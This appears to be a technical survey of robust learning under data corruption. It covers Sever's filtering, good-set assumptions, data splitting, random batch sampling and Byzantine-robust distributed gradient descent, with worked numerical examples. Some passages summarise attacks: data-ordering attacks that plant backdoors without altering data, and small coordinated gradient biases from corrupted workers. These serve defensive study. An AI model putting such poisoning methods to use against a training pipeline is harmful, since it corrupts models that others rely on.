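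If the adversary sets the 100 readings to 8 instead, the first fit is 5.3 and the average score is about 1.7. With a stopping threshold of 2σ², Sever stops immediately and returns 5.3. The error of 0.3 is about the size of the σ√ε floor.

### Why the good set has to stay the same

Step 5 removes each sample with probability proportional to its score, so the expected number of samples removed from any group is proportional to the group's total score. The good set has variance of at most about σ² in the chosen direction, so when the average score is many times σ², samples outside the good set account for at least half of the total score. Each round therefore removes, on average, at least as many samples from outside the good set as from inside it.

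The proof tracks the number of samples outside the good set that are still in the data, plus the number of samples in the good set that Sever has removed. This total starts at no more than εn and, on average, never rises. So with probability at least 9/10, it never exceeds 10εn, and Sever removes at most 11εn samples. When Sever stops, the remaining samples differ from the good set by a number of order εn, and their gradients have little variance in any direction. By the Cauchy–Schwarz calculation above, their average gradient is within order σ√ε of the true one. Their average gradient is also close to zero, because Sever has just fitted the model to these samples, so the true gradient is also small.

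(The constants are not generous. One step of the proof needs two thirds of the samples to remain, which 11εn removals allow only if ε is below about 3 per cent. The theorem itself requires only that ε be below some unspecified constant.)

This total is meaningful only if the good set is the same in every round. Otherwise, a sample that Sever correctly removed at one parameter may belong to the good set at the next, and the total can jump.

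If the good set can differ for each parameter, Sever could remove an entire clean dataset, as an artificial example shows. The example has 1,000 clean samples in 20 groups of 50, and the range of possible parameters is divided into 20 intervals. In each interval, a different group has enormous gradients, half of them positive and half negative, while the other 950 samples behave normally. Every parameter then has a good set, but no sample belongs to all of these sets. If the first fit lands in the first interval, Sever removes the first group and refits. If the new fit lands in the second interval, Sever removes the second group. If the fits passed through all 20 intervals, Sever would remove all 1,000 samples.

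In *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Gao, Lowy and colleagues (2025) call the assumption behind Sever a "uniform good set" and warn that the filtering may fail to converge without it. Sever always stops within n rounds, because every round except the last removes at least one sample, but too few clean samples may remain by then.

### What Sever guarantees

Most training procedures stop when the average gradient on their data is small but not zero. Let γ be the greatest length that this gradient may have when the procedure stops. With probability at least 9/10, Sever returns a parameter where the length of the true gradient ∇F(w) is at most γ plus σ√ε times a constant that doesn't depend on the number of parameters. This holds for any loss that meets the good-set conditions, convex or not.

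If F is convex, a small gradient also limits the excess risk. Convexity gives

F(w) − F(w*) ≤ ∇F(w)·(w − w*),

where w* is the best parameter. When the learner searches a region of radius r, the excess risk is therefore at most of order r(σ√ε + γ). If F is strongly convex with constant m, the bound improves to order (εσ² + γ²)/m, because near the bottom of a parabola the height grows with the square of the slope. In the running example, with exact fitting, this is of order 0.1. That agrees up to a constant with the excess risk of 0.05 at a distance of σ√ε from the truth.

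In least-squares regression, the gradients become more variable as w moves away from w*, so Diakonikolas and colleagues run Sever several times, each time searching a smaller region around the previous answer. They prove that, when the noise has variance 1, this recovers the coefficients to within order √ε from about d⁵/ε² samples, which is a billion samples for 10 covariates and 1 per cent corruption.

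### The tests on spam and drug design

Sever worked in practice with far less data. In their 2019 experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues used a simpler version that removes a fixed share of the samples, those with the highest scores, each round and stops after a set number of rounds. The adversary in these experiments only added points, so it was weaker than the one the theory allows.

The first test used a linear spam classifier trained on 4,137 Enron emails, with 5,116 features. Its error was 3 per cent without planted emails. When planted emails made up 1 per cent of the data, Sever's error was at most 7.34 per cent under any of the attacks tried, while the worst errors of the other defences ranged from 13.43 to 20.48 per cent.

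At 3 per cent, Sever's worst error rose to 13.53 per cent, though the error stayed at or below 7 per cent on 42 of 48 attacks. In the other six, the first model classified some of the planted emails correctly. The classifier's loss has a gradient of exactly zero for any email classified correctly by a wide enough margin, so Sever could not detect these emails from their gradients. They got high scores only after Sever had removed other planted emails and refitted the model. Running three rounds of removal instead of the original two brought the error on all six attacks down to 7.4 per cent or less.

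The second test used regression to predict how strongly compounds affect a protein, training on 3,084 compounds with 410 features. The attack added points whose covariates and responses cancelled the relationship in the clean data, so the fitted coefficients were near zero. With 10 per cent corruption, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other methods and 1.23 on uncorrupted data. Most of the other methods, such as removing the points with the largest loss, did worse than removing nothing. The added points looked ordinary by the measures these methods used, so the methods removed mostly clean data, which gave the added points more influence.

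### Filtering again at every step

In an appendix to the same paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues describe a simpler algorithm. At every gradient step, the learner computes the gradients of all n samples at its current parameter, runs a robust mean estimator on them, and moves the parameter in the direction opposite the estimate. Each step starts again from the full dataset, including any samples filtered out in earlier steps.

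This algorithm requires only that each parameter have its own good set, an assumption that Gao and colleagues call "many good sets". In the example with 20 groups, the learner would ignore whichever 50 samples had enormous gradients at its current parameter and use them again once it had moved away from that parameter.

Diakonikolas and colleagues describe the gain as "somewhat more general assumptions" about the data. They compare the two algorithms' speed, practicality and data requirements, but not their corruption models. For both algorithms, the adversary corrupts the dataset once, before training.

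Sever's developers preferred it in practice because filtering the whole dataset at every step is much slower than ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Sever usually needed only a few rounds of training, and each round could use existing software designed for the problem. The theory of its running time is less complete. According to the University of Washington notes on robust optimisation, about d refits are enough after some preprocessing, but it is unknown whether the number can be cut to a power of log d. According to the same notes, the difference between the two good-set assumptions is hardly noticeable in practice.

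### Why gradient errors don't build up

Each estimate in this algorithm is slightly wrong, and training may take thousands of steps. For a strongly convex loss, the errors don't accumulate, because each step also removes part of the error left by earlier ones.

Let a_t be the distance from w_t to the minimum w*. If F is a parabola, F(w) = (m/2)(w − w*)², then its gradient is m(w − w*), and a step with the exact gradient multiplies the distance by 1 − ηm. For any smooth F that is strongly convex with constant m, an exact step with a small enough η shrinks the distance by at least this factor. If the estimated gradient is off by at most α, the step lands at most ηα away from where the exact step would have. Therefore

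a_{t+1} ≤ (1 − ηm)a_t + ηα.

Applying this T times gives

a_T ≤ (1 − ηm)^T a_0 + ηα[1 + (1 − ηm) + (1 − ηm)² + …].

The sum in brackets is at most 1/(ηm), so

a_T ≤ (1 − ηm)^T a_0 + α/m.

The first term goes to zero as training continues, and the second is of order α. In the running example, m = 1 and α is about 0.316. A learner that starts at distance 10 from θ and uses η = ½ is within 0.33 of θ after ten steps, and within about 0.316 in the long run.

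If F is convex but not strongly convex, nothing pulls the learner back at a fixed rate, so the proof bounds the excess risk instead of the distance. Let D be the diameter of the region that the learner searches, meaning the largest distance between two parameters in it. (In the previous section, D stood for the true distribution.) After each step, the learner moves back to the nearest point of the region if it has left it. Gao and colleagues show that if the gradient of F changes by at most β per unit of distance and η = 1/β, each step satisfies

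F(w_{t+1}) − F(w*) ≤ (β/2)(a_t² − a_{t+1}²) + αD.

The αD term is there because a gradient error of length α can mislead the learner by at most α times the distance to w*. Adding up T of these inequalities cancels all the squared distances except the first and the last. By convexity, the average of the parameters then has an excess risk of at most

βD²/(2T) + αD.

After many steps, only the αD term remains. When α is of order σ√ε, the excess risk is of order Dσ√ε, which matches Sever's guarantee for convex losses. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) considers learners that prepare for the worst of several distributions near the true one. It gives a bound of the same form, with D replaced by the distance from the starting point to w*.

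Both calculations require only that the gradient estimate at each step t be within α of the true gradient, and a good set at w_t is enough for that, whichever samples are corrupt. The adversary could therefore restore the samples it had corrupted and corrupt a different tenth of the dataset before every step. Each estimate would be as accurate as before, and both bounds would still hold, as long as the clean data still contained a good set at each parameter the learner visits.

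Sever's proof doesn't extend to an adversary that changes which samples it corrupts. After a change, samples Sever has already removed become clean, and the newly corrupted ones are still in the data. The total the proof tracks could then rise by up to 2εn with each change.

The same calculation gives no better result when the adversary must keep its first choice, because it allows every gradient error to have length α and point in the worst direction, whether or not the corruption could produce such a sequence of errors.

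### Good sets on a grid

The appendix on filtering at every step doesn't specify how many samples are enough for the assumption of many good sets to hold. Gao and colleagues give that number for convex losses and weaken the assumption further.

At a single fixed parameter, the problem is ordinary robust mean estimation. If the clean gradients have variance of at most σ² in every direction, then about d/ε samples almost certainly contain a good set, even if a few of the gradients are enormous. But the learner might visit any of infinitely many parameters. One solution is to prove that good sets exist at a finite number of closely spaced parameters, and that a set good at one of these is also good nearby. Gao and colleagues show that this works, but only if each sample's gradient never lies too far from the average or changes too abruptly.

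Their main algorithm avoids that requirement by never estimating a gradient between grid points. It covers the search region with a grid and, at each step:

1. finds the grid point w′ nearest to the current parameter w;
2. computes the gradients of all the samples at w′;
3. estimates their mean robustly;
4. takes a gradient step from w with that estimate.

The grid is fine enough that w and w′ are never more than σ√ε/β apart. The true gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, so using w′ instead of w adds an error of at most σ√ε, no larger than the error corruption already causes. Good sets therefore need to exist only at the grid points, an assumption Gao and colleagues call "dense good sets". Only the expected loss F has to be smooth.

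With 1,000 parameters, the grid has far too many points to list, but the learner can find the nearest one by rounding each coordinate. Although the proof needs good sets at all the grid points at once, the number of extra samples this takes grows only with the logarithm of the number of points, which is about d times another logarithm. Ordinary sampling error in d dimensions already grows in this way, so the grid increases the number of samples needed only by logarithmic factors.

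With high probability, the resulting excess risk is at most of order

Dσ(√ε + √(d/n)),

ignoring logarithms. The first term comes from corruption and the second is ordinary sampling error. They are equal at n = d/ε, which is 10,000 samples for d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1. The bound is then about 0.63Dσ, ignoring constants. More data can bring it down towards 0.32Dσ but no further.

Gao and colleagues also extend the algorithm to cases where σ is unknown or F isn't smooth. If σ is unknown, the learner runs the filter at one parameter, uses the variance of what remains to find a lower bound on σ, and makes the grid finer to match. If F has corners, the learner evaluates each sample's loss at a slightly shifted parameter, with a different random shift for each sample, which smooths out the corners on average. The resulting bound also depends on how steep F is.

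### No algorithm can do better

Gao and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches their rate up to constants and logarithms. The corruption term follows from the argument behind the σ√ε floor for means, in which the adversary makes two distributions look alike. Suppose w is a single number between −D/2 and D/2 and the loss is −wx. Under the first distribution, x is σ/√ε with probability ε and 0 otherwise, so its mean is σ√ε and the best parameter is D/2. The second distribution flips the sign of x, so the best parameter is −D/2.

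In either world, the adversary can set the roughly εn nonzero samples to zero, so the learner must choose the same w in both. Its excess risk is (D/2 − w)σ√ε in the first world and (D/2 + w)σ√ε in the second. These sum to Dσ√ε, so at least one is Dσ√ε/2 or more.

(The proof in the paper pairs the first of these distributions with one whose mean is zero. That pair doesn't quite work, because every parameter is optimal when the mean is zero, and a learner can choose the parameter that is best for the other distribution without any risk. Using two mirror-image distributions repairs the argument.)

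The sampling term arises even without an adversary. Gao and colleagues use data whose d coordinates are each σ or −σ, with a slight bias of order 1/√n towards one value. From n samples, the learner can't reliably tell the direction of the bias in every coordinate, and its mistakes add up to an excess risk of order Dσ√(d/n).

The lower bound assumes an adversary that corrupts the dataset only once. Gao and colleagues state the upper bound for the same adversary, but their proof relies on a good set of samples at each grid point, so the bound would still hold if the adversary chose new samples to corrupt before every step. For a learner that keeps a single dataset, letting the adversary choose again therefore raises the best achievable excess risk by at most constant and logarithmic factors.

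### How much data each assumption needs

If the same good set must work for every parameter, the learner can't ignore the samples that have very large gradients at a particular w, because other samples may have them at other values of w. Sever's analysis therefore takes all the uncorrupted samples as the good set and assumes that no clean gradient is ever further than some distance L from the true gradient. The required number of samples depends on L/σ, the ratio of the largest possible deviation to the typical one.

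Diakonikolas and colleagues put this number at about dL²/(εσ²), ignoring logarithms. In the full version of their paper, Gao and colleagues argue that the proof misapplies Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value. They replace the number with

dL²/(εσ²) + dL⁴/σ⁴.

With d = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and L/σ = 10, the first term is 1,000 × 100/0.1, or 1 million, and the second is 1,000 × 10,000, or 10 million.

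| Assumption | What must exist | Algorithm | Sufficient samples | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform good set | One set that is good at every parameter | Sever | dL²/(εσ²) + dL⁴/σ⁴ | 11 million |
| Many good sets | A good set for each parameter | Robust gradient descent | d/ε, if each sample's loss is well behaved | 10,000 |
| Dense good sets | A good set for each grid point | Robust gradient descent with rounding | d/ε | 10,000 |

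A ratio of 10 is favourable to Sever. If the gradient noise is spread evenly over 1,000 directions, its typical length is √1,000 × σ, or about 32σ, and L must be at least that large. The corrected formula then gives about a billion samples. If the length of clean gradients has no upper limit, as with Gaussian noise, L is infinite and the formula gives no guarantee.

However, nobody has shown that Sever needs 11 million samples, only that 11 million are enough. The correction may also be too pessimistic. Its extra term comes from bounding the average of squared deviations, which can each be as large as L² = 100σ² but average only about σ². Hoeffding's inequality uses only the upper limit. The 2019 proof cites a Chernoff bound at this step, and one form of that bound also uses the average, which seems to be enough to recover the original figure of 1 million.

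For some common models, the gap disappears. In logistic regression and linear classifiers like the one in the spam test, the gradient of the loss is the covariate vector x multiplied by a number between −1 and 1, so in any direction the gradient is no larger than x, whatever the parameter. Diakonikolas and colleagues take the uncorrupted samples, leave out those with unusually long covariate vectors, and show that this one set meets the variance condition at every parameter. They also weaken the condition on the mean, so that the average gradient has to be accurate only at the best parameter, as long as the average loss is accurate everywhere. Sever then needs only about d/ε samples, the same 10,000 as the algorithms that allow a different good set for each parameter.

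## Reusing the data, splitting it, or drawing new batches

A robust mean estimator is accurate, with high probability, when the clean points are independent draws from one distribution. The clean gradients meet this condition at any parameter the learner chose before seeing the data, such as its starting point w₀. They may not meet it at w₁, the parameter after the first step, because the learner computed it from the same samples. *Robust descent using smoothed multiplicative noise* (2018) warns that a learner who reuses its data therefore can't simply take an error bound for a single fixed parameter and apply it at every step.

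In an extreme case, reusing the data misleads a learner even without an adversary. Suppose the learner fits a regression with 100 covariates to 100 clean samples. Least squares fits every response exactly, so every sample's gradient at the fitted parameter is zero. Any sensible estimator, robust or not, then estimates the true gradient as zero. But the fitted parameter is wrong because it fits the noise, and the true gradient there may be large.

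The running example does not have this problem, because an error in the estimated mean of the readings produces the same gradient error at every w, regardless of how the learner reached that w.

### What each remedy costs

One remedy is to prove that the gradient estimate is accurate at every parameter simultaneously. The guarantee then holds however the learner chose the current parameter, so every step can use all n samples. The grid argument in the previous section is one such proof and adds only logarithmic factors to the sample size.

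The gap between a uniform guarantee and a guarantee for a single estimate is wider when the problem has structure that makes the single estimate easier. *Two-Stage Robust Sparse Gradient Methods for Regression Under Heavy-Tailed Designs* (2026) considers regression with p covariates in which the model uses only about s at a time. Its gradient estimator has a setting that must be of order ln p for the estimate to be reliable at one parameter, and of order s ln p for it to be reliable at all of them. With p = 10,000 and s = 20, ln p is about 9 and s ln p is about 184, and the larger value leads to a worse error rate. Uniform proofs may also need stronger assumptions about the clean data. *Securing Distributed Gradient Descent in High Dimensional Statistical Learning* (2018) assumes that large gradients are exponentially rare to prove its uniform bound, which excludes heavy-tailed data.

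A second remedy is to split the dataset into T batches and use each for one step. The learner computes w_t from earlier batches only, so it has not yet used batch t. Each estimate uses n/T samples instead of n, which raises its sampling error from about σ√(d/n) to σ√(dT/n). The corruption error stays at about σ√ε, so splitting does little harm as long as n is at least dT/ε.

The learner can also collect a new batch for every step. This takes as much data in total as splitting, and it requires a source that keeps supplying data with a limited share of corruption. For 10 parameters, 2 per cent corruption and 20 steps, one good gradient estimate takes about d/ε = 500 samples, which gives these totals:

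| Remedy | Total samples | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse, with a uniform guarantee | 500, times logarithmic factors | Clean gradients that behave well at every parameter |
| One dataset, split | 10,000 | A split that spreads the corrupted points evenly |
| A new batch for each step | 10,000 | A limit on the corruption in every new batch |

### Robust gradient descent with a split

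Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, gave one of the standard analyses of splitting. Their learner proceeds as follows:

1. Choose the number of steps T in advance and divide the n samples into T batches.
2. At step t, compute the gradients at w_t of the samples in batch t.
3. Estimate their mean robustly.
4. Take a gradient step with that estimate, and move back to the nearest allowed parameter if the step left the search region.

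The gradient estimator for data with outliers comes from Lai and others. It discards extreme outliers and finds the half of all directions in which the remaining gradients vary most. In the other half, corruption can't have moved the mean far, so the estimator takes an ordinary average there. It repeats this within the high-variance half until only one direction is left. With enough data, its error is of order σ√(ε ln d).

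Each estimate has a small chance of failing. The chance that at least one of T estimates fails is at most the sum of their individual chances, so Prasad and colleagues divide the total failure probability they will accept equally among the T estimates.

Their convergence proof extends the earlier calculation for inexact gradients by letting the gradient error grow with the distance from the minimum, as it does in regression. Suppose the error is at most λ‖w − w*‖ + α. For a loss that is strongly convex with constant m, and a small enough step size η, the distance to w* after T steps is at most

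κ^T × (starting distance) + α/(m − λ), with κ = 1 − η(m − λ).

This requires λ to be smaller than m. More corruption makes λ larger, and in Prasad and colleagues' regression experiments, the method stayed at its starting point once the corrupted fraction was high enough.

Increasing T shrinks the first term but makes the batches smaller, which increases α. In the running example, take 10,000 readings, 2 per cent corruption, η = ½ and a starting distance of 10. Ignoring constants, the bound is

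10/2^T + √0.02 + √(T/10,000).

| Steps | Readings per batch | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.48 |
| 12 | about 833 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 500 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.24 |

Reusing all 10,000 readings at every step would give about 0.15. Splitting is only modestly worse here because the first term falls so quickly that a dozen steps are enough. In general, the number of steps needed grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy.

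Prasad and colleagues call splitting "a device introduced for theoretical convenience" and expect that a more complicated uniform argument could remove the need for it. Splitting makes each batch independent of the parameter at which the learner uses it, so a theorem about estimating one mean applies directly at every step. The method itself does not require using each sample only once.

### Later work, with and without splitting

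Gao and colleagues' grid confirmed this expectation for convex losses, but many later papers still split the data. One is Das and Batra's *Tractable Gaussian Phase Retrieval with Heavy Tails and Adversarial Corruption* (2026). Phase retrieval, which arises in X-ray crystallography, means recovering a signal from measurements that record only the square of a linear combination of its components. The loss isn't convex overall, but it is strongly convex near the true signal. Das and Batra find a starting point in that region with a robust version of principal component analysis, then run robust gradient descent with a new batch at each step. They leave open whether a single batch would be enough.

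*Convex Basins in Single-Index Model Loss Landscapes* (2026) covers a broader class of models, in which the response depends on a single linear combination of the covariates. Its method also splits the data at random, and the paper relies on Das and Batra's argument about how evenly a split distributes the corrupted samples.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the number of steps, which would leave more data for each batch. Newton's method uses second derivatives as well as gradients, and near the minimum its error can fall as (½)^(2^t). Four steps then reduce the error by a factor of 65,536, while gradient descent with κ = ½ needs 16. In *Robust empirical risk minimization via Newton's method*, Ioannou, Pydi and Loh (2023) developed a robust version, although their general error bound has an extra factor of d. In *On the Benefits of Accelerated Optimization in Robust and Private Estimation*,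 Marchis and Loh (2025) find that momentum, a common way to speed up gradient descent, reduces the number of steps only by a constant factor for strongly convex losses.

Ioannou and colleagues use the whole dataset at every step instead of splitting it, and they add up the failure probabilities of the estimates over all the steps. This sum covers any T parameters fixed in advance, but the method chooses its parameters using the same data, so the argument seems to have a gap. Either splitting the data or using a bound that holds uniformly over the parameters would fill it.

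Splitting the data does not always make the batches independent. Prasad and colleagues assume Huber contamination, under which they are. Under the strong contamination that Das and Batra allow, an adversary that has seen the whole clean sample can choose its planted points in one batch according to the clean points in another. The parameter the learner computes from the first batch then depends on clean data in the second. The subsampling theorem fixes this by reducing the adversary to one that commits before the data exist, but it requires a far larger dataset. If the learner instead collects each batch after computing w_t, the new clean samples are independent of w_t even under strong contamination.

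### When one corrupted dataset becomes many

Suppose an adversary has corrupted 200 of 10,000 samples, or 2 per cent. If the learner reuses the whole dataset, it processes the same 200 corrupted samples at every step. If it splits the data into 20 batches of 500 and uses one per step, each step has a different set of about 10 corrupted samples, even though the adversary acted only once. Each sample appears in only one step, so the learner can't build up a record of which ones are reliable.

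Corruption under a random split is still milder than full per-iteration corruption. The adversary chose its 200 points before training, without knowing which parameter each would meet, and it can't control how many fall into each batch. Drawing new batches can remove both restrictions. If the adversary sees w_t and may then corrupt any 2 per cent of the next batch, it has the full power of per-iteration corruption. If the new batches are instead independent draws from one fixed mixture, as in Huber contamination, the adversary can't respond to training. A proof that only bounds the error at each step gives the same guarantee in all these cases, provided every batch stays within its corruption budget.

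The split has to be unpredictable for this to hold. Suppose the learner takes the samples in file order and the adversary knows this. The adversary can then put all 200 corrupted samples into one batch of 500, making that batch 40 per cent corrupt. A trimmed mean tuned for 2 per cent corruption would cut the top 20 points and leave 180 corrupted ones, which could move the estimate any distance.

The effect of an error also depends on which batch it occurs in. In the running example with η = ½, an error in the first batch's estimate halves at every later step and ends up about a millionth of its original size. Half of an error in the last batch's estimate remains in the final answer, so the adversary would attack the last batch.

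### How evenly a random split spreads the corruption

In a random split, a batch of 500 contains 10 corrupted samples on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. The chance that a particular batch contains more than 20 (4 per cent of the batch) is about 1 in 1,000. With 20 batches, the chance that at least one does is about 2 per cent.

Das and Batra prove a general version. Let B be the batch size. The learner draws each batch without replacement, so the number of corrupted samples in it follows a hypergeometric distribution. A standard tail bound shows that the probability of a corrupted fraction of ε + t or more is at most exp(−2t²B). Adding this up over T batches gives a probability of at most

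T · exp(−2t²B)

that any batch reaches ε + t. The batches don't have to be independent for this step, which is just as well, because a corrupted sample in one batch can't also be in another.

The bound is loose when ε is small. With ε at 2 per cent and 20 batches of 500 samples, it guarantees with 99 per cent probability only that every batch is less than 10.7 per cent corrupt. Lowering that limit to 4 per cent, or 2ε, would take about 9,500 samples per batch.

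Das and Batra also state a sharper form of the tail bound, but their final result uses the simpler one. The sharper form replaces 2t² with

KL(ε + t, ε), where KL(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

With this form, batches of 500 stay below about 4.9 per cent with 99 per cent probability, and about 960 samples per batch are enough for 4 per cent. The improvement is larger for smaller ε, because the required batch size grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

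### Small mini-batches

Stochastic gradient descent often uses much smaller batches. With 10 per cent corruption, a batch of 20 contains two corrupted samples on average, but about 43 of every 1,000 batches contain five or more, which is too many for a robust rule that can withstand only four bad gradients. With batches of one, a tenth of the steps would use only a corrupted sample, which could not be detected because the batch has no other samples to compare it with.

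*Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) analyzes a method that filters samples by their loss. If the batch size is large enough compared with the number of corrupted samples in the dataset, every batch is guaranteed to contain enough clean samples. A smaller batch may consist entirely of corrupted samples, so the convergence result for smaller batches assumes that the probability of drawing a corrupted sample is small enough.

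Batches of moderate size can avoid this. When a tenth of the data is corrupt, the sharper tail bound implies that 260 samples per batch are enough to keep every one of 1,000 batches below 20 per cent corruption, with 99 per cent probability. For 10,000 batches, each would need only about 50 more samples.

### Random sampling has to be trusted

All these calculations assume that the adversary can't influence or predict which samples go into which batch. Random sampling is therefore a trusted component of the training system, though descriptions of the threat model often mention only the data. Batch selection may depend on storage systems, loading software and a random number generator, and an attacker who controls any of these may be able to choose the batches.

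Such an attacker doesn't need any corrupted data. Suppose the running example has 1,000 clean readings with Gaussian noise, which the learner takes in batches of 20 with η = ½. In random order, the final guess is typically about 0.13 from θ. If the readings arrive sorted from lowest to highest, the last batches contain only the largest ones, and the guess ends up about 2 above θ, more than six times the 0.316 floor for 10 per cent corruption. Robust estimation within each batch doesn't help, because the readings in the last batch are close together.

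Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, tested this kind of attack on neural networks. They point out that stochastic gradient descent assumes uniform random sampling, which is "rarely tested or enforced". Over one pass through the data, the order of the batches affects the training update only in terms of order η² and above, where η is the step size. A small bias in those terms can build up over many steps.

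On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a model trained normally reached 90.5 per cent accuracy on test images. When the attacker rearranged individual images across batches, the best accuracy at any point in training was between 26 and 31 per cent. The models reached that peak during the first pass through the data, while the attacker was still observing, and afterwards did little better than random guessing. Changing only the order of whole batches did much less damage, lowering accuracy to between 78 and 80 per cent on CIFAR-10 and hardly changing it on a set of news articles.

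Shumailov and colleagues also created backdoors using only unaltered training examples, by selecting ones whose combined gradient resembled that of poisoned data. When the attacker had access to the model, the trigger succeeded 91 per cent of the time on average, compared with 99 per cent for poisoned images. Without access, it succeeded 68 per cent of the time.

Inspecting the dataset would not reveal any of these attacks. A learner can guard against them by choosing the order itself from a secret random seed and checking that it receives the samples it requested.

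## A fixed group of corrupted workers that send new messages each round

So far the adversary has corrupted data, and the learner has computed every gradient itself. In distributed training, a central server holds the parameter and relies on n workers for the gradients. A corrupted worker can choose each message based on how training has gone so far, so it doesn't have to commit to anything before training starts.

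Each round of distributed stochastic gradient descent has three steps:

1. The server sends the current parameter w_t to all the workers.
2. Each honest worker draws a new sample, computes its gradient at w_t and sends it back.
3. The server combines the n messages into one vector and takes a gradient step with it.

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) gives a standard version of the threat model. Up to δn of the n workers are Byzantine. They are the same workers in every round, and they may coordinate their messages. The server is honest but doesn't know which workers are Byzantine.

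Honest workers draw new samples every round, so their noise is independent of w_t and the difficulties of reusing data don't arise. In this section, σ² is the mean squared noise in one honest gradient, summed over all parameters. In the running example, which has one parameter, σ² is still 1.

### Robust aggregation rules

Since a single corrupted worker can move a plain average any distance, a robust aggregation rule replaces the average in step 3 with something that stays near the mean of the honest messages. Suppose the expected squared distance between any two honest messages is at most ρ². Karimireddy and colleagues call a rule robust if its output x̂ satisfies

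E‖x̂ − x̄‖² ≤ cδρ²,

where x̄ is the honest mean and c is a constant. The output must equal the honest mean if there are no corrupted workers, or if all the honest workers agree. For independent gradients ρ² is 2σ², so the error is of order σ√δ, the same floor as in mean estimation.

Three especially common aggregation rules are the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and Krum. The first two work on each coordinate separately, and the trimmed mean drops the δn largest and δn smallest values before averaging. Krum returns the worker's message with the smallest total squared distance to its nearest neighbours.

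Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) collect proven bounds for these rules in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*. Each bound gives a coefficient q such that the squared error is at most q times the average squared distance of the honest messages from their mean.

| Rule | Formula for q | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 6 + 6δ/(1 − 2δ) | 6.75 | 6.06 |
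| Coordinate-wise median | 4(1 + δ/(1 − 2δ))² | 5.06 | 4.08 |
| Trimmed mean | 6δ/(1 − 2δ) · (1 + δ/(1 − 2δ)) | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Lower limit for any rule | δ/(1 − 2δ) | 0.125 | 0.01 |

For Krum and the median, q stays large even when hardly any workers are corrupt, so these bounds don't meet Karimireddy and colleagues' definition. A tighter proof would not fix this. Suppose an odd number of honest workers each send 1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but Krum and the median always return 1 or −1. Karimireddy and colleagues also construct a skewed distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26, and adding honest workers does not remove this difference.

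### A small bias that accumulates

Even a good aggregation rule leaves an error of order σ√δ in each round. Noise from honest workers changes direction between rounds and largely cancels out, but an adversary can push the error in the same direction every round.

Suppose that in the running example the server uses a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest of the ten readings. The honest noise is Gaussian, and the corrupted worker always reports a very high number. The server drops that number every time, but it also drops the lowest honest reading. The remaining eight average about 0.19 too high, so the guess settles that far above θ however long training runs.

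Here the curvature of the loss stops the guess from drifting further, but on a nearly flat stretch of a loss the drift continues. With a step size of 0.01 and a bias of σ√δ = 0.316 per round, the bias moves the parameter by 3.16 over 1,000 rounds. The honest noise, averaged over ten workers, moves it by only about 0.1 over the same rounds.

Attacks that repeat a small bias in this way are called time-coupled. In a well-known example, published by Baruch and others in 2019, the corrupted workers estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest gradients and all send the mean shifted by a fraction of a standard deviation. Many honest messages lie further from the mean than theirs, so their messages don't look suspicious in any single round.

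### Why a method without memory can't detect it

A memoryless method uses only the current round's messages. To see what it misses, take the pair of situations behind the σ√ε floor and repeat them in every round with many workers. In the first, θ is 5, every honest worker reads exactly 5, and the corrupted tenth always report 8.16. In the second, no worker is corrupt, but each reading has a one in ten chance of being 8.16 and is otherwise 5, so θ is 5.316. (The adversary can imitate the chance variation in the number of high readings by having some of its workers report 5.)

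More rounds don't help a server that ignores which worker sent each message, since each round looks the same in both situations. Averaging the server's own updates over time doesn't help either, because they are already biased. Karimireddy and colleagues prove a lower bound of order δσ²/m on the excess risk of all such methods, where m is the strong convexity constant.

You can quickly tell the two situations apart by checking which workers report 8.16. In the first, the same workers report it every time. In the second, a particular worker has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of reporting it 20 times in a row.

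This is consistent with the original convergence result for Krum, a memoryless method. As Roberts and Smyth (2022) describe it in *A Simplified Convergence Theory for Byzantine Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*, the result guarantees that the gradient goes to zero, but it assumes that the noise is small compared with the true gradient. With ten workers, one of them corrupt, their formula requires the gradient to be more than 4.8 times as long as the typical noise. In the running example, this holds only while the guess is more than 4.8 away from θ. Roberts and Smyth's own proof doesn't state this condition, but they note that showing Krum is robust enough for their theorem requires a similar one.

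A memoryless server can reduce the noise by having each worker average b gradients and send the result. The floor then falls to σ√(δ/b), but every round needs b times as many samples.

### Averaging one worker over time

When the corrupted workers stay the same, the server can instead average each worker's messages over many rounds. If an honest worker's noise has variance σ² in one round, its average over T rounds has variance σ²/T. The argument that gave a floor of σ√δ now applies to these averages, so the adversary can shift the overall mean by only about σ√(δ/T) without standing out.

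In the running example, subtracting a worker's message from w_t recovers its reading. The server can therefore average each worker's readings directly:

| Rounds | Noise in an honest worker's average | Offset a corrupted worker can hide | Resulting shift in the mean | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.16 | 0.316 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.316 | 0.032 | 0.0005 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.032 | 0.0032 | 0.000005 |

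If a worker is off by 3.16 in every round, its average after 100 rounds would be more than 30 standard deviations off. A corrupted worker can still cause a shift of 0.032 without being detected, which is about the same size as the sampling error of the nine honest workers, 0.033. With 1,000 workers and the same corrupted fraction, the sampling error would be ten times smaller, but the undetected shift would still be 0.032.

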